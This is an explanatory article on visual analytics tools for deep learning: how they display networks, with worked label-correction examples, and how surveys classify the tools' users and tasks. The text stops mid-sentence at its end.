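# Who uses visual analytics tools for deep learning, and for which tasks

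## What visual analytics tools show of a neural network

Visual analytics tools for deep learning are interactive programs for inspecting neural networks, the kind of model behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. A typical tool puts several linked charts on one screen. One chart might show how a network's error fell during training, while another might arrange thousands of photographs so that those the network processes similarly are close together. When the user selects points in one chart, the others change to match. Many of these tools come from visualisation researchers, who call their field VIS4ML, short for "visualisation for machine learning". For *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026), Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues collected 184 papers on such tools, for neural networks and other kinds of machine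 learning, from ten years of the field's main conference, IEEE VIS.

Visual analytics tools exist because a trained network does not come with an explanation of its behaviour. That behaviour depends on millions of numbers, often many more, that no person wrote. When the network misidentifies a bird, nobody can find the reason by reading those numbers.

### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, into output numbers, such as a probability for each of ten kinds of bird. Its smallest part is the neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 0.8 and −0.3 has a weighted sum of 0.2. If the non-linear function keeps positive sums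 and replaces negative ones with zero, the activation is also 0.2. If the second weight were −0.6, the sum would be −0.4 and the activation would be zero.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next. For a given input, a layer's activations form a vector, a list with one number per neuron.

Training sets the weights. A program feeds the network batches of examples with labels, which are the right answers supplied by people. It then computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Next it computes the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would change the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch, and training usually takes several. Afterwards the developer measures accuracy on test examples not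 used in training. The weights stay fixed after training, so a chart of them describes the network as a whole. Activations still change with each input, and charting them shows how the network handles particular inputs.

A layer's vector also represents the input. If two photographs have nearly the same vector, the later layers will produce nearly the same output for both. Researchers call such a vector an embedding.

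Networks differ in how their layers connect. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, slides small filters across the image to detect local patterns. In its attention layers, a transformer, the design behind large language models, computes how much each word should draw on every other word in the text. It recomputes these attention weights for every input, while the trained weights stay fixed. Visual analytics tools have only partly shifted from convolutional networks to transformers. Convolutional networks appear in 24.5% of the papers that Xing and colleagues collected, and transformers and large language models in 19.6%.

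### Five things to display

The survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) sorts what a tool can display into five groups: the architecture, the learned weights, single neurons, vectors in high-dimensional space, and summary measures.

Visual analytics tools usually show a network's architecture as a node-link diagram, with boxes for operations or layers and lines for the data that flow between them. These diagrams work well for small networks, but in large ones the lines cross so often that the diagram becomes what researchers call a "hairball". Designers reduce this problem by moving the most heavily connected boxes out of the main diagram and drawing them separately. A node-link diagram can also show the learned weights, using colour or line thickness for the sign and size of each weight. For a convolutional network, a tool can also draw the filters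 as small images.

Tools commonly display the activity of single neurons as a heatmap, in which colour represents a number. A tool might shade each word of a sentence according to how strongly one neuron responds to it. Heatmaps also show feature attribution, which gives every pixel or word a score that estimates how much it contributed to the network's output. Attribution heatmaps are easy to confuse with activation heatmaps like the first example, where a bright word produces a strong response in one neuron but may have little bearing on the output.

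A layer with 512 neurons represents each photograph as a vector, a point in 512-dimensional space, which a screen cannot show directly. A projection maps these points to two dimensions and is designed to keep similar vectors close together, but some information is always lost. The popular projection method t-SNE can produce quite different pictures of the same data depending on its settings. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review of such methods, warns that a projection can suggest clusters that the data do not contain.

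Summary measures describe the network's behaviour in a few numbers. Developers watch loss and accuracy on line charts that gain a point after every epoch. If the loss stays flat or rises over the first epochs, they know that something is wrong, but not what is causing it. Averages over groups of inputs, such as all photographs with the same label, are also summary measures.

Most tools combine several of these, and their charts tend to be ordinary. Xing and colleagues found common statistical charts in 69% of the papers they reviewed and table-like displays of many variables in 60.9%. Diagrams of networks or hierarchies were much less common.

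### From a picture to an analysis

Thomas and Cook gave an early definition of visual analytics as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces", which excludes static visualisations such as a heatmap printed in a journal article. In *Visual Analytics*, Keim, Andrienko and colleagues (2008) also required automated analysis, combined with interactive displays to help people understand large data sets and make decisions about them. They noted that ordinary visualisation need not serve an analysis task and often does not use advanced algorithms.

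In a simple example from *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025), the tool projects 196,630 wine reviews onto a map, finds dense clusters automatically and labels them. A user can then filter the map to American, French and Italian wines within a range of scores, select a point far from the rest, and read the review behind it, which a printed map would not allow.

*Knowledge Generation Model for Visual Analytics* (Sacha, Stoffel and colleagues, 2014) describes how users reason as they interact with a visual display. The user takes an action, such as selecting a group of points, and looks at how the display responds. Anything interesting is a finding, including the absence of an expected pattern. A finding becomes an insight once the user can interpret it in terms of the problem. Weak evidence leads only to a hypothesis, which the user then tries to confirm or refute with further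 actions. Sacha and colleagues speak of knowledge only when the user trusts the accumulated evidence. A cluster that someone spots in a projection is therefore at first only an assumption that needs checking.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a network to tell ten kinds of bird apart and tests it on 10,000 photographs, 1,000 for each label. The network gets 9,400 right, an accuracy of 94%.

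A developer opens a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each label and one column for each answer the network can give. In this table, 90 of the cells are for errors, so 600 errors spread evenly would put six or seven in each. But one cell holds 240 photographs labelled "crow" that the network classified as ravens. The opposite mistake occurs only 12 times. If the network were simply bad at telling the two birds apart, one would expect more ravens classified as crows as well.

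Next the developer selects the 240 photographs, and a projection of the network's last hidden layer (the one just before the output) highlights them. About 190 sit in the middle of the cloud of correctly classified ravens, and the other 50 lie along the border between ravens and crows. The network computes its answer from these activations, so any photograph it classifies as a raven must lie on the raven side of the border. A position deep inside the cloud is more informative, because it means that the network processes these photographs like ordinary ravens. Since projections distort distances, the developer also compares the original vectors and finds that the 190 are as close to the average raven as correctly classified ravens are.

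The birds may be mislabelled ravens, or the network may be responding to something else that these photographs share with pictures of ravens, such as snow in the background. The developer can't tell which from the activations alone, so she asks an ornithologist to relabel all 240 photographs without seeing the old labels or the network's answers. She also mixes in 100 crow photographs that the network classified as crows. The ornithologist identifies 192 of the 240 as ravens and finds no wrong labels among the 100. Correcting the 192 labels brings the network to 9,592 right answers out of 10,000, or 95.9%, without any change to its weights. The other 48 are real errors. If the same people labelled the training photographs, the developer should check those labels next, correct them and retrain the network.

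Real tools support much the same procedure. Bäuerle, Neumann and Ropinski (2018), in *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks*, built one that leads users from a network's errors to suspicious labels. To catch annotators who misunderstand a whole class (their example is geese labelled as ducks throughout), it counts the photographs in each cell of the confusion matrix, which in the invented case gives 240. To catch single slips, it gives each misclassified photograph a score:

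score = (p_max + 1 − p_label) / 2

Here p_max is the highest probability that the network gives to any class, and p_label is the probability it gives to the labelled class. A photograph labelled "crow" scores 0.975 if the network gives 0.97 to raven and 0.02 to crow. If the network gives 0.51 to raven and 0.47 to crow, the photograph scores 0.52 and appears much further down the list. With a network that is 92% accurate, the user has to look at no more than 8% of the data. But the method assumes that most labels are right, since otherwise the network would learn the mistakes too.

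DataDebugger, another tool for finding and correcting wrong labels, starts from a map of the training data instead of the network's errors. According to *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (2023), the user corrects a few labels by hand and marks those examples as trusted, and an algorithm then extends the corrections to similar examples and flags more labels that may be wrong.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how often the images that classifiers get wrong are mislabelled. It used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs that other researchers have since relabelled by hand. Of the original labels, 11.1% were wrong. The share was 28% among the images that ResNet-50, a widely used network, misclassified, and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in the comparison got wrong. One network's errors are therefore a good place to look for bad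 labels, but a developer still has to check them, because most of the images ResNet-50 misclassified were labelled correctly.

### Users, tasks and the evidence about them

Here, a user is a person who works with a tool to learn or decide something about a network, and a task is what that person wants to achieve. *A Multi-Level Typology of Abstract Visualization Tasks* (Brehmer and Munzner, 2013) describes a task by why someone performs it, how, and with what inputs and outputs. This description can be used to distinguish a task from a mouse click. In the bird example, the developer wants to find the cause of the crow errors and does this by selecting a cell and comparing vectors. The inputs are test photographs with their labels and activations, and the output is a list of wrong labels.

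The evidence for who performs which tasks comes from tool authors' stated intentions, counts in surveys of published tools, and observations of people at work.

Intended users are the easiest to identify, because nearly every paper on a tool names the people it should help. But a paper can name them before anyone has used the tool. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents an interactive tool that compares how difficult an image is for people, for the network, and as measured from the surrounding data, so that a user can tell a data problem from a model problem. The paper leaves evaluation with users to future work.

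Surveys count such papers, and their totals depend on which papers the surveyors include. In *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*, La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023) started with 196 papers and kept 67. They excluded, among others, papers on teaching tools built on simplified simulations and on tools that only monitor performance. These exclusions suit a survey of explanation methods, but they mean that nobody can use the 67 papers to estimate how many tools serve students or how many developers only want to monitor training. Surveyors also rely on papers rather than observing users, so when they list a tool as made for doctors, they are repeating the paper's description. Surveys also miss tools that companies build for their own engineers and never publish, even if many people use them every day.

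Observations of actual use are the most direct evidence of who uses these tools and for which tasks, but they are scarcer than other evidence and have their own bias. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) examined 52 VIS4ML papers in detail. In 27 of them, someone acted on a model or its data after learning something from the tool. That person was an expert user in only 15 papers; in the other 12, the authors acted in their own case studies. The papers' studies of user needs had between 2 and 20 participants, and in three papers the authors themselves served as the experts. Many demonstrations also used well-known benchmark data, where there may be little left to discover.

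Of the 184 papers in Xing and colleagues' more recent study, 60.3% report a concrete action within the tool, 12.5% an action outside it, 12% an action that the authors only envisage, and 15.2% no action. Unlike Subramonyam and Hullman, Xing and colleagues did not record whether an expert or an author took the action. The 60.3% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these papers that show someone other than the authors changing a model or its data from within the tool.

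## How surveys group the users

Surveys have mostly grouped users either by how much they know about deep learning or by what they do with a network. The two groupings usually agree, but not always. For example, a senior researcher who downloads a finished translation network and runs it on her own letters knows a lot about deep learning but only applies this network.

### Sorting people by what they know

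Hohman and colleagues built their 2018 survey around six questions: why people visualise deep learning, who they are, what they look at, and how, when and where they do it. They illustrate the questions with an invented example, in which model developers (who) want to interpret what a network has learned (why). The developers look at the activations of a convolutional network (what) in a t-SNE projection (how) after training (when) to solve an urban planning problem (where). The survey's main table has a row for each of 38 representative works and a column for each possible answer.

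Hohman and colleagues list four purposes under "why". The most common is interpretation, which means understanding how a network decides and what it has learned. Debugging means finding and fixing faults. Comparison means choosing between networks that all work reasonably well. The fourth purpose is teaching.

Under "who", they list three groups, in order of how much people know about deep learning:

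- Model developers are researchers and engineers who build, test and deploy networks for a living. They know from experience which kind of network suits which data, and tools for them tend to expose many technical settings.
- Model users may have a technical background but are new to neural networks. They take a well-known design, train a small network, or start from weights that someone else has trained. Artists who make work with neural networks also belong here.
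- Non-experts usually know nothing about deep learning. Most tools for them are for teaching, but the group also includes people who simply use a device or an app with AI in it.

These groups overlap. A developer may use a teaching tool to sharpen her intuition, and a survey can mark the same tool under several groups. This is realistic, but it makes each group's share of the works hard to calculate from the marks. If a survey marked 20 works for developers and 15 for model users, the number of different works could be anywhere from 20 to 35.

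*A user-based taxonomy for deep learning visualization* (Yu and Shi, 2018) pairs each of four user groups with one purpose: beginners with teaching, practitioners with assessing a network's architecture, developers with debugging and improvement, and experts with visual explanation. These pairs cover 4 of the 16 possible combinations. Yu and Shi wanted to help readers find a tool quickly, so they also made a table of methods and tools with the year, the goal and the types of network each one works with. A beginner can go straight to the teaching tools, but a practitioner whose network keeps failing has to look under developers. Hohman and colleagues ask "who" and "why" separately, which allows for 12 combinations of group and purpose.

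It is also not quite clear who the practitioners are. In the Chinese abstract of the same paper, Yu and Shi describe the groups as having different background knowledge and call the second group novices, though a practitioner in the ordinary sense might have ten years of experience.

Later researchers have adapted these groups. *explAIner* (Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues, 2019) presents an add-on to TensorBoard, Google's program for following a network's training. The paper keeps Hohman and colleagues' model developers and model users but replaces the non-experts with "model novices", who want to learn about machine learning or how to apply it in their own field. It has no separate group for consumers of AI products, so someone who only talks to a voice assistant, a non-expert for Hohman and colleagues, doesn't really fit any of its groups.

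### Sorting people by what they do with a network

The other common scheme comes from work on a single tool. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis* to examine recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running memory of it in their activations. Before designing the tool, they met members of a natural language processing group and a computational biology group, and identified three roles from these meetings.

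Architects develop new kinds of network or modify existing ones for new fields. They train many variants and compare how well each works and what it has learned. Trainers, such as bioinformaticians, take a known architecture and train it for a problem in their own field. End users take a network that someone else has trained and apply it to new data. They may never need to know how training works, but they want to explain the results and find out what happened when something goes wrong. Strobelt and colleagues consider end users the most common role and give data scientists and product engineers as examples.

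Strobelt and colleagues consider these roles general to neural networks, but meetings with two groups are a small basis for that claim. The roles are still practical, because it is easier to observe whether someone designs, trains or applies a network than to measure how much they know. They also allow for people changing roles. The researcher with the translation network is an end user that afternoon, even if she works as an architect the rest of the week.

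La Rosa and colleagues adopted the three names for their 2023 survey but changed the meaning of "end user". Their end users know little or nothing about deep learning and use finished networks in their own field. Their examples are clinicians, other domain experts and the public, whereas Strobelt and colleagues listed data scientists and product engineers. Trainers in the 2023 survey have a background in deep learning and apply existing architectures to new fields, mostly by changing the data and the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as how far each training step shifts the weights). The groups are still named for what people do, but who belongs in each now depends in large part on their knowledge of deep learning.

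### What one survey's counts mean

Of the 67 tools in their survey, La Rosa and colleagues assigned 27 to architects, 30 to trainers and 10 to end users. These counts don't support the conclusion that researchers make slightly more tools for trainers than for architects.

La Rosa and colleagues assigned each tool to only one group, the least expert one that can use and fully understand it. They assume that architects and trainers can understand any tool made for end users, while trainers and end users can hardly understand a tool made for architects. If a paper named several groups of intended users, they chose the least expert. If it named none, they went by the people who took part in the evaluation, or by whichever group best fitted the description of the tool. In 24 of the 67 papers, there were no such participants because the only evaluation was a scenario that the authors played through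 themselves.

LSTMVis is a good example of how the rule works. Strobelt and colleagues designed it mainly for architects and added trainers after feedback on their first prototype. Trainers are the less expert of the two, so La Rosa and colleagues count LSTMVis as a tool for trainers. (Hohman and colleagues discuss it under model users.)

The 27 tools for architects are therefore the ones that only architects can fully understand. To find how many tools each group can use, one has to add the tools assigned to every less expert group:

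| Group | Tools assigned to it | Tools it can use, if the rule holds |
|---|---|---|
| Architects | 27 (40%) | 27 + 30 + 10 = 67 (100%) |
| Trainers | 30 (45%) | 30 + 10 = 40 (60%) |
| End users | 10 (15%) | 10 (15%) |

Counted this way, architects rather than trainers have the most tools, and the ratio of tools for architects to tools for end users rises from 2.7 to 6.7.

But 67 is an upper limit, because an architect may understand a tool for cardiologists and have no reason to use it. She may also not understand it, since reading a display of a patient's heart rhythm takes medical knowledge that architects usually lack. La Rosa and colleagues' rule puts all expertise on a single scale that leaves out medical knowledge, though they note that medical tools often contain views that fit one task and hardly transfer even to other medical tasks.

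La Rosa and colleagues also recorded what kind of explanation each tool offers. Besides feature attribution, they distinguish four kinds. Learned features are the patterns that a neuron or a layer has come to recognise. Model behaviour covers regularities in how the network reacts to many inputs, such as the strategy of a network that plays a game. A counterfactual is a version of the input, changed as little as possible, for which the network gives a different answer. An explanation by example shows training examples that the network treats much like the present input. Many tools offer more than one kind, so the columns add up to more than the number of tools:

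| Kind of explanation | Architects (27 tools) | Trainers (30 tools) | End users (10 tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 13 | 17 | 10 |
| Learned features | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| Model behaviour | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Counterfactuals | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Examples | 6 together with trainers | 6 together with architects | 1 |

The figures for model behaviour are less certain than the rest, because they add up to 18 while La Rosa and colleagues give a total of 13 elsewhere in the survey.

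All ten tools for end users offer feature attribution, compared with about half of those for architects. None of the ten shows learned features or model behaviour, and La Rosa and colleagues conclude that these kinds of explanation are specific to experts in deep learning. That may well be true, but these counts are weak evidence for it. La Rosa and colleagues did not test whether end users such as doctors can understand a display of learned features. Where a paper named no users and had no participants, they had to judge which group could follow the tool. Anyone who already believes that such displays are too hard for doctors will assign the tools to architects or trainers, leaving none for end users. Tool designers may have made the same assumption when they named their intended users.

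The ten tools also provide little evidence about the public, even though the definition of end users includes it. Five of them apply feature attribution to time series, such as a patient's measurements over several days, and four of those five are for health care. La Rosa and colleagues describe the public as a group that existing tools do not yet serve. Across the survey, 48 of the 67 tools are not for a particular field, and their users are typically deep learning experts. Of the other 19, five are for games, four for linguistics and four for medicine.

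The count for end users also depends on whether teaching tools are included. La Rosa and colleagues left them out but cite five, including TensorFlow Playground, a web page where anyone can build a tiny network and watch it learn. Hohman and colleagues treat it as a leading example of a tool for non-experts. Adding just these five to the end-user group would raise its share from 15% to 21% (15 of 72). The 15% is therefore the share of explanation tools that people without training in deep learning can use, and the share for visual analytics tools in general is probably higher.

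### Where the groups match and where they don't

The table below places seven kinds of people in the four schemes. If a scheme's authors did not mention one of these kinds, the entry is the group with the closest definition.

| Person | Hohman and colleagues | Strobelt and colleagues | La Rosa and colleagues | Yu and Shi | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who designs new networks | Model developer | Architect | Architect | Developer or expert | Yes, though Yu and Shi have two groups |
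| Engineer who trains a known design on new data | Model developer or model user, depending on experience | Trainer | Trainer | Practitioner | Mostly |
| Data scientist who applies a finished network | Model user | End user | Trainer or end user, depending on knowledge | Practitioner | No |
| Doctor who works with a network's output | Non-expert | End user, at a stretch | End user | No clear place | No |
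| Student learning how networks work | Non-expert | No place | End user, but most teaching tools are excluded | Beginner | No |
| Member of the public who uses an app | Non-expert | No place | End user | No clear place | No |
| Researcher who studies how a finished network works | Model developer | Architect | Architect | Expert | Only loosely |

The schemes agree most about people who design networks and least about people who use a network they didn't train, mainly because the schemes define "end user" differently. Strobelt and colleagues use the term for people such as data scientists and consider this the most common role. La Rosa and colleagues found the fewest tools for end users, by which they mean people such as doctors. Together, these statements don't show that the largest group of users has the fewest tools.

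Sources also differ in how they group domain experts. Strobelt and colleagues describe trainers as experts in the field to which they apply a network, while La Rosa and colleagues give domain experts as an example of end users. TrustMLVis, an online collection of papers on visualisation and trust in machine learning, puts practitioners and domain experts in one category.

No scheme in the table has a separate group for the researcher in the last row, who analyzes a trained language model to learn how it works and may not design, train or apply anything. She fits best among the architects, since Strobelt and colleagues include understanding what a network has learned among an architect's aims. But an architect wants that understanding in order to build a better network, and she may have no such goal.

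### The objection that the groups are too coarse

Better definitions or more groups might not fix these mismatches. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that the underlying problem is the use of a single label for a person, which combines what the person knows, what position they hold and what they want. Their examples come from research on interpretable machine learning, a much broader field that includes visual analytics.

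They argue that job roles group together people with different needs. In one scheme they discuss, doctors and patients are both "consumers" of a model. Both use it to make decisions, the doctor about which treatment to recommend and the patient about whether to accept it. But the doctor has medical training and the patient usually does not, so they probably need different explanations. Grouping people by role also implies that their needs stay the same, but someone who has worked with a model for a year may want to see different things than on the first day, even in the same job.

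Suresh and colleagues object to grouping users by level of expertise because a scale from novice to expert leaves out much of what people know. They point to an earlier study of medical practitioners who were about to work with an AI assistant. These practitioners wanted an introduction to AI, so they would rank near the bottom of a scale of machine learning knowledge. Yet they already understood from working with other clinical technology that a model's output would not be perfect, and they could suggest cases on which to test it.

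Finally, Suresh and colleagues object to inferring people's goals from the group they belong to. Nearly everyone who deals with a model wants to know whether to trust it. Debugging is a less obvious example of a shared goal. People affected by a model's decisions may notice its errors first because they have to live with them, yet surveys usually list debugging as a task for developers.

This last objection fits Yu and Shi well, because they give each group exactly one goal. It seems less fair to Hohman and colleagues, whom Suresh and colleagues also criticise. Hohman and colleagues list users and purposes in separate columns, so their scheme allows for non-experts who debug.

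Some of the tools that La Rosa and colleagues reviewed support the objection. ProtoSteer, which they list as a tool for end users, works with a network that compares each input with a set of typical cases. The user can change those cases to change how the network decides. La Rosa and colleagues call this an unusual task for end users, since it is more common in tools for architects. In one scenario for DECE, a tool for exploring counterfactuals, a student whom a classifier has rejected for graduate school uses the tool to find out which test scores to improve. The student needs no knowledge of deep learning to want this, but La Rosa and colleagues list DECE as a tool for trainers.

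### Separating knowledge from needs

Suresh and colleagues describe a person by what kind of knowledge they have and what it is about, rather than by a single label. Formal knowledge is the theory people learn through long education. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theory, which people gain by practicing with tools. Personal knowledge comes from experience and includes memories and values. Each kind can be about machine learning, about the field the data come from, or about the "milieu", the physical and social surroundings in which people encounter the model.

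Suresh and colleagues tested the framework by applying it to 58 papers on interpretability and its users. At least two of them coded each paper. The numbers in brackets show how many papers mention people with each combination. A paper can count in several cells.

| Knowledge about | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training (15) | Using standard software and ready-made models (23) | Tricks of the trade, such as settings that tend to work (2) |
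| The field of the data | Medical theory or case law (19) | The working practice of a clinician or an auditor (17) | Having had the illness oneself (12) |
| The milieu | Theories of society, such as how past lending policies shaped a neighbourhood (4) | Familiarity with virtual assistants and recommendation systems (10) | Values and cultural background (13) |

Suresh and colleagues treat what a person wants as a separate part of the description. They name two long-term goals (understanding a model and building trust in it) and seven more concrete objectives. The most common objectives in the 58 papers are to debug or improve a model and to justify an action based on its output, with 21 papers each. Only 7 papers mention people who want to contest a decision, and 6 mention people who want to know how a system uses their data. Most of these papers argue for the objectives on legal grounds and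 do not offer a method.

Suppose the ornithologist from the previous section doesn't just relabel photographs for the developer but also uses the visual analytics tool herself. Hohman and colleagues would probably call her a non-expert, and La Rosa and colleagues would call her an end user. Both terms suggest a simple display, perhaps with a heatmap that explains one answer at a time. Suresh and colleagues would instead describe her as someone with formal and instrumental knowledge of the field and little knowledge of machine learning, whose objective is to debug. For that, she needs to see many suspicious photographs side by side, in large format and with the place and date of each, and she needs a way to correct the labels, but she doesn't need to see the layers or the loss curve.

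The same approach divides Hohman and colleagues' model users into smaller groups. A tool for applied engineers can use the terms of the standard software, which they already know. Suresh and colleagues suggest that a tool for artists or domain experts, who know other instruments, might resemble the ones they already work with.

Suresh and colleagues admit that personal knowledge is hard to classify in their framework. For example, loan applicants learn how to deal with banks as part of everyday life, so their knowledge belongs partly to finance and partly to the milieu. The framework also excludes some aims, such as persuading a user to accept the model's advice. Suresh and colleagues left persuasion out because it is the company's aim, and the framework's objectives are limited to what users want for themselves.

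Their test was also fairly easy to pass. They report that every category appears in more than one paper, but they had developed the framework partly from the same literature. They also excluded papers that mention users only in passing, for example in a remark that interpretability is important for doctors.

### Counting tools and describing people

That exclusion would be a serious problem for anyone using the framework to survey visual analytics tools. If a paper says only that a tool is for doctors, a surveyor can quickly assign it to end users. She can guess that the doctors have formal medical knowledge, but she can't tell how familiar they are with AI systems or what they want to do with the explanation. Even if every paper gave all the details, nine kinds of knowledge and seven objectives make 63 combinations, so 67 tools would average about one per combination. She could still total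 the rows and columns, as Suresh and colleagues did, but the totals wouldn't show which users have which objectives.

Broad user groups make it possible to count tools, and the choice of how to assign tools to groups depends on what one wants to count. La Rosa and colleagues assign each tool to a single group, so the counts add up to the total number of tools, and another team could repeat the count a few years later to look for a trend. But the count doesn't show how many tools serve several groups. Hohman and colleagues keep that information by letting a tool belong to more than one group, but their group counts can then add up to more than the number of tools. A survey could allow both counts with little extra work by recording every group that a paper names and marking the least expert one.

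The broad groups are much less helpful for designing a tool or testing it with people. A study that recruits "end users" could end up with a product engineer, a nurse or a passer-by. Suresh and colleagues show how their categories can narrow this down. If a study of a diagnostic model can't recruit enough doctors, medical students may be an acceptable substitute because they share the doctors' formal knowledge of medicine. They would be less suitable if the tool relied on years of practice with patients, which they lack. For a study of explanations for loan decisions, Suresh and colleagues warn that participants should have life experience similar to that of the loan applicants. All of these participants could count as end users under La Rosa and colleagues' definition.

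## How surveys classify the tasks and the stages of work

Surveys of visual analytics tools also classify what people do with the tools and when. Their classifications differ partly because they define tasks differently. Some define a task by the user's goal, such as finding the cause of an error. Others define it by the part of the network on display or by the stage of work on the network.

### Understanding, diagnosis and refinement

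Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models*, divide the work into understanding, diagnosis and refinement. Understanding means finding out why a model behaves as it does, or why two models differ. Diagnosis means finding out why training failed to converge (the loss never settled) or produced a poor model. Refinement means using that knowledge to make the model more accurate or more robust. In one example of refinement, a user looked at images arranged in a tree by similarity and picked 43 for training, some from the core of the tree and some from the ends of its branches. A classifier trained on them reached 97.43% accuracy.

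In 2017, most tools were for understanding models, and Liu and colleagues describe the work on diagnosis and refinement as initial attempts. Their scheme has only these three categories, so it leaves out preparing data and monitoring a model in use. For example, correcting training labels to improve a model counts as refinement, but checking the labels before any model is trained fits no category.

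*Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* keeps the three tasks as general goals and adds six narrower ones that users perform on data: present, explore, assess, compare, generate and improve. The survey derived these six by collecting the verbs in the requirements sections of 143 papers, 81 of them on deep learning, and merging similar verbs. The list therefore reflects what tool authors thought their users needed.

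### Architecture, training and features

In *A task-and-technique centered survey on visual analytics for deep learning model engineering*, Garcia, Telea and colleagues (2018) cover only neural networks and classify tasks by what a developer needs to understand about them. Architecture understanding is about how the layers and settings affect performance, training analysis is about why training went well or badly, and feature understanding is about which aspects of the input the network uses and how it gets from them to an answer.

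Of the 40 works in Garcia and colleagues' table, 36 support feature understanding, 10 architecture understanding and 7 training analysis, with some counted more than once. Only three let a developer analyse a network while it is still training, and only one compares networks. The count of 7 for training analysis is a little uncertain, because Garcia and colleagues discuss DeepEyes, a tool that can show which layers have stopped learning, under that task but don't mark it there in the table.

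The 36 partly reflect where Garcia and colleagues searched. Their search included machine learning and computer vision conferences, where researchers publish many methods for producing heatmaps or synthetic images. Grad-CAM, one of the 36, is a method for producing heatmaps, not an interactive tool.

Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that their set of tasks leaves out the analysis of training data and performance, as well as much of model comparison. They had found hardly any tools for analyzing training data.

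### Before, during and after model building

*A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) sorts 259 papers on all kinds of machine learning by stage of work, then by task within each stage. Almost all the papers date from 2010 to 2020.

| Stage | Task | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Before model building | Improving the quality of the data | 31 |
| Before model building | Improving the quality of the features | 6 |
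| During model building | Understanding the model | 30 |
| During model building | Diagnosing the model | 19 |
| During model building | Steering the model | 29 |
| After model building | Understanding results for static data | 43 |
| After model building | Understanding results for data that change over time | 101 |

"Steering" is close to what Liu and colleagues call refinement, and by this count steering tools had become almost as common as tools for understanding. But many of them are for older methods such as topic models, which sort documents by subject.

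More than half of the papers (144) are in the last stage, "after model building". Yuan and colleagues treat model building as continuing until deployment, so they count tools that examine the errors of a fully trained classifier as "during". The tools in the last stage help people explore a model's results, such as the subjects of social media posts, and usually don't show the model's internal workings. TopicPanorama, for example, matches the topics that different companies' texts have in common. Yuan and colleagues list it under understanding results, but Liu and colleagues list it under refinement because a public relations manager can use it to separate wrongly matched topics.

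The stage "before model building" includes a tool by Bäuerle and colleagues that uses a trained network's errors to find wrong labels, so the stage's name doesn't strictly describe when the work happens. The three stages are better understood as three things a person can work on: the data, the model or the model's results.

*Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* describes understanding, diagnosis and refinement as well recognised in the field. They may be, but Shixia Liu of Tsinghua University co-wrote that survey, the 2017 paper and Yuan and colleagues' survey, so the three papers' agreement is not independent evidence.

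### Coding what the user sees and changes

Xing and colleagues studied how human knowledge gets into a model through visual analytics. Nobody can observe this directly, so they recorded what each tool displays, what it lets the user do, and what change its paper reports.

The survey began with 198 papers from 33 relevant sessions of the IEEE VIS conferences from 2016 to 2025, plus 57 from other sessions chosen by title. After all 255 were read, 184 remained. The excluded papers included surveys, papers that use machine learning to produce better visualisations, and papers that apply machine learning and visual analytics to a problem in some field without using the visual analytics to support the machine learning itself.

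Their coding scheme has 24 categories. Nine describe the machine learning, including the type of model, the users, and whether the work belongs to development or deployment. Six describe the display, six the interaction and three the user's actions. For the stage of work, the coders could choose more than one of six options:

- preparing the data
- preparing the learning, which includes choosing settings before training
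- training the model
- evaluating the trained model
- using the deployed model
- monitoring by a third party.

Xing and colleagues use "ML task" to mean what the model does, such as classification (43.5% of papers), language processing (21.7%) or clustering (17.4%). The user's task is closer to their list of actions, which includes editing labels, selecting samples and changing the architecture.

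Six of the researchers coded the papers after three rounds of practice that began with ten papers. Pairs of coders then independently coded 41 papers and agreed in 94.21% of cases. This rate is high, but it does not account for chance agreement, which is often frequent when one answer is very common. For example, if a yes-or-no category applied to 90% of papers, two coders guessing at random in that proportion would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Single coders handled most of the remaining papers, and a second coder checked the doubtful cases and a random sample. Xing and colleagues later merged some categories, split others and recoded the affected papers.

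### One complaint in four schemes

In a hypothetical example, a network identifies animals in photographs from wildlife cameras, and a ranger complains that it fails on night images. The network's overall test accuracy is 92.4%, which hides the problem. The developer splits the test results by time of day and finds that the network is right about 1,728 of 1,800 daytime photographs (96%) but only 120 of 200 night photographs (60%).

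Next she looks at what the network responds to. A feature attribution heatmap of one misclassified fox is brightest on a patch of glare behind the animal. Garcia and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a network mistook a dog for a wolf because of the snow in the background. They warn that such a heatmap explains only one image, and that a developer has to look at many before drawing a conclusion about the whole class. So she also projects the activations of the last hidden layer and finds the night foxes in a cluster of their own, next to the badgers. Garcia and colleagues report a comparable split for a network that reads house numbers, where light digits on a dark background and dark digits on a light one formed separate clusters. The problem here is that the night foxes are so close to the badgers, rather than the split itself, since the network can still give both fox clusters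 the same answer.

Only 400 of the 20,000 training photographs were taken at night, and the loss on those 400 hardly fell during training. The developer adds 3,000 labelled night photographs, retrains the network and compares it with the old one on night photographs she has not examined before. Liu and colleagues point out that viewing and correcting the results for many test samples may encourage overfitting, where a model does well on those samples but not on new ones.

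None of the surveyors discuss this case, but their definitions suggest the following categories:

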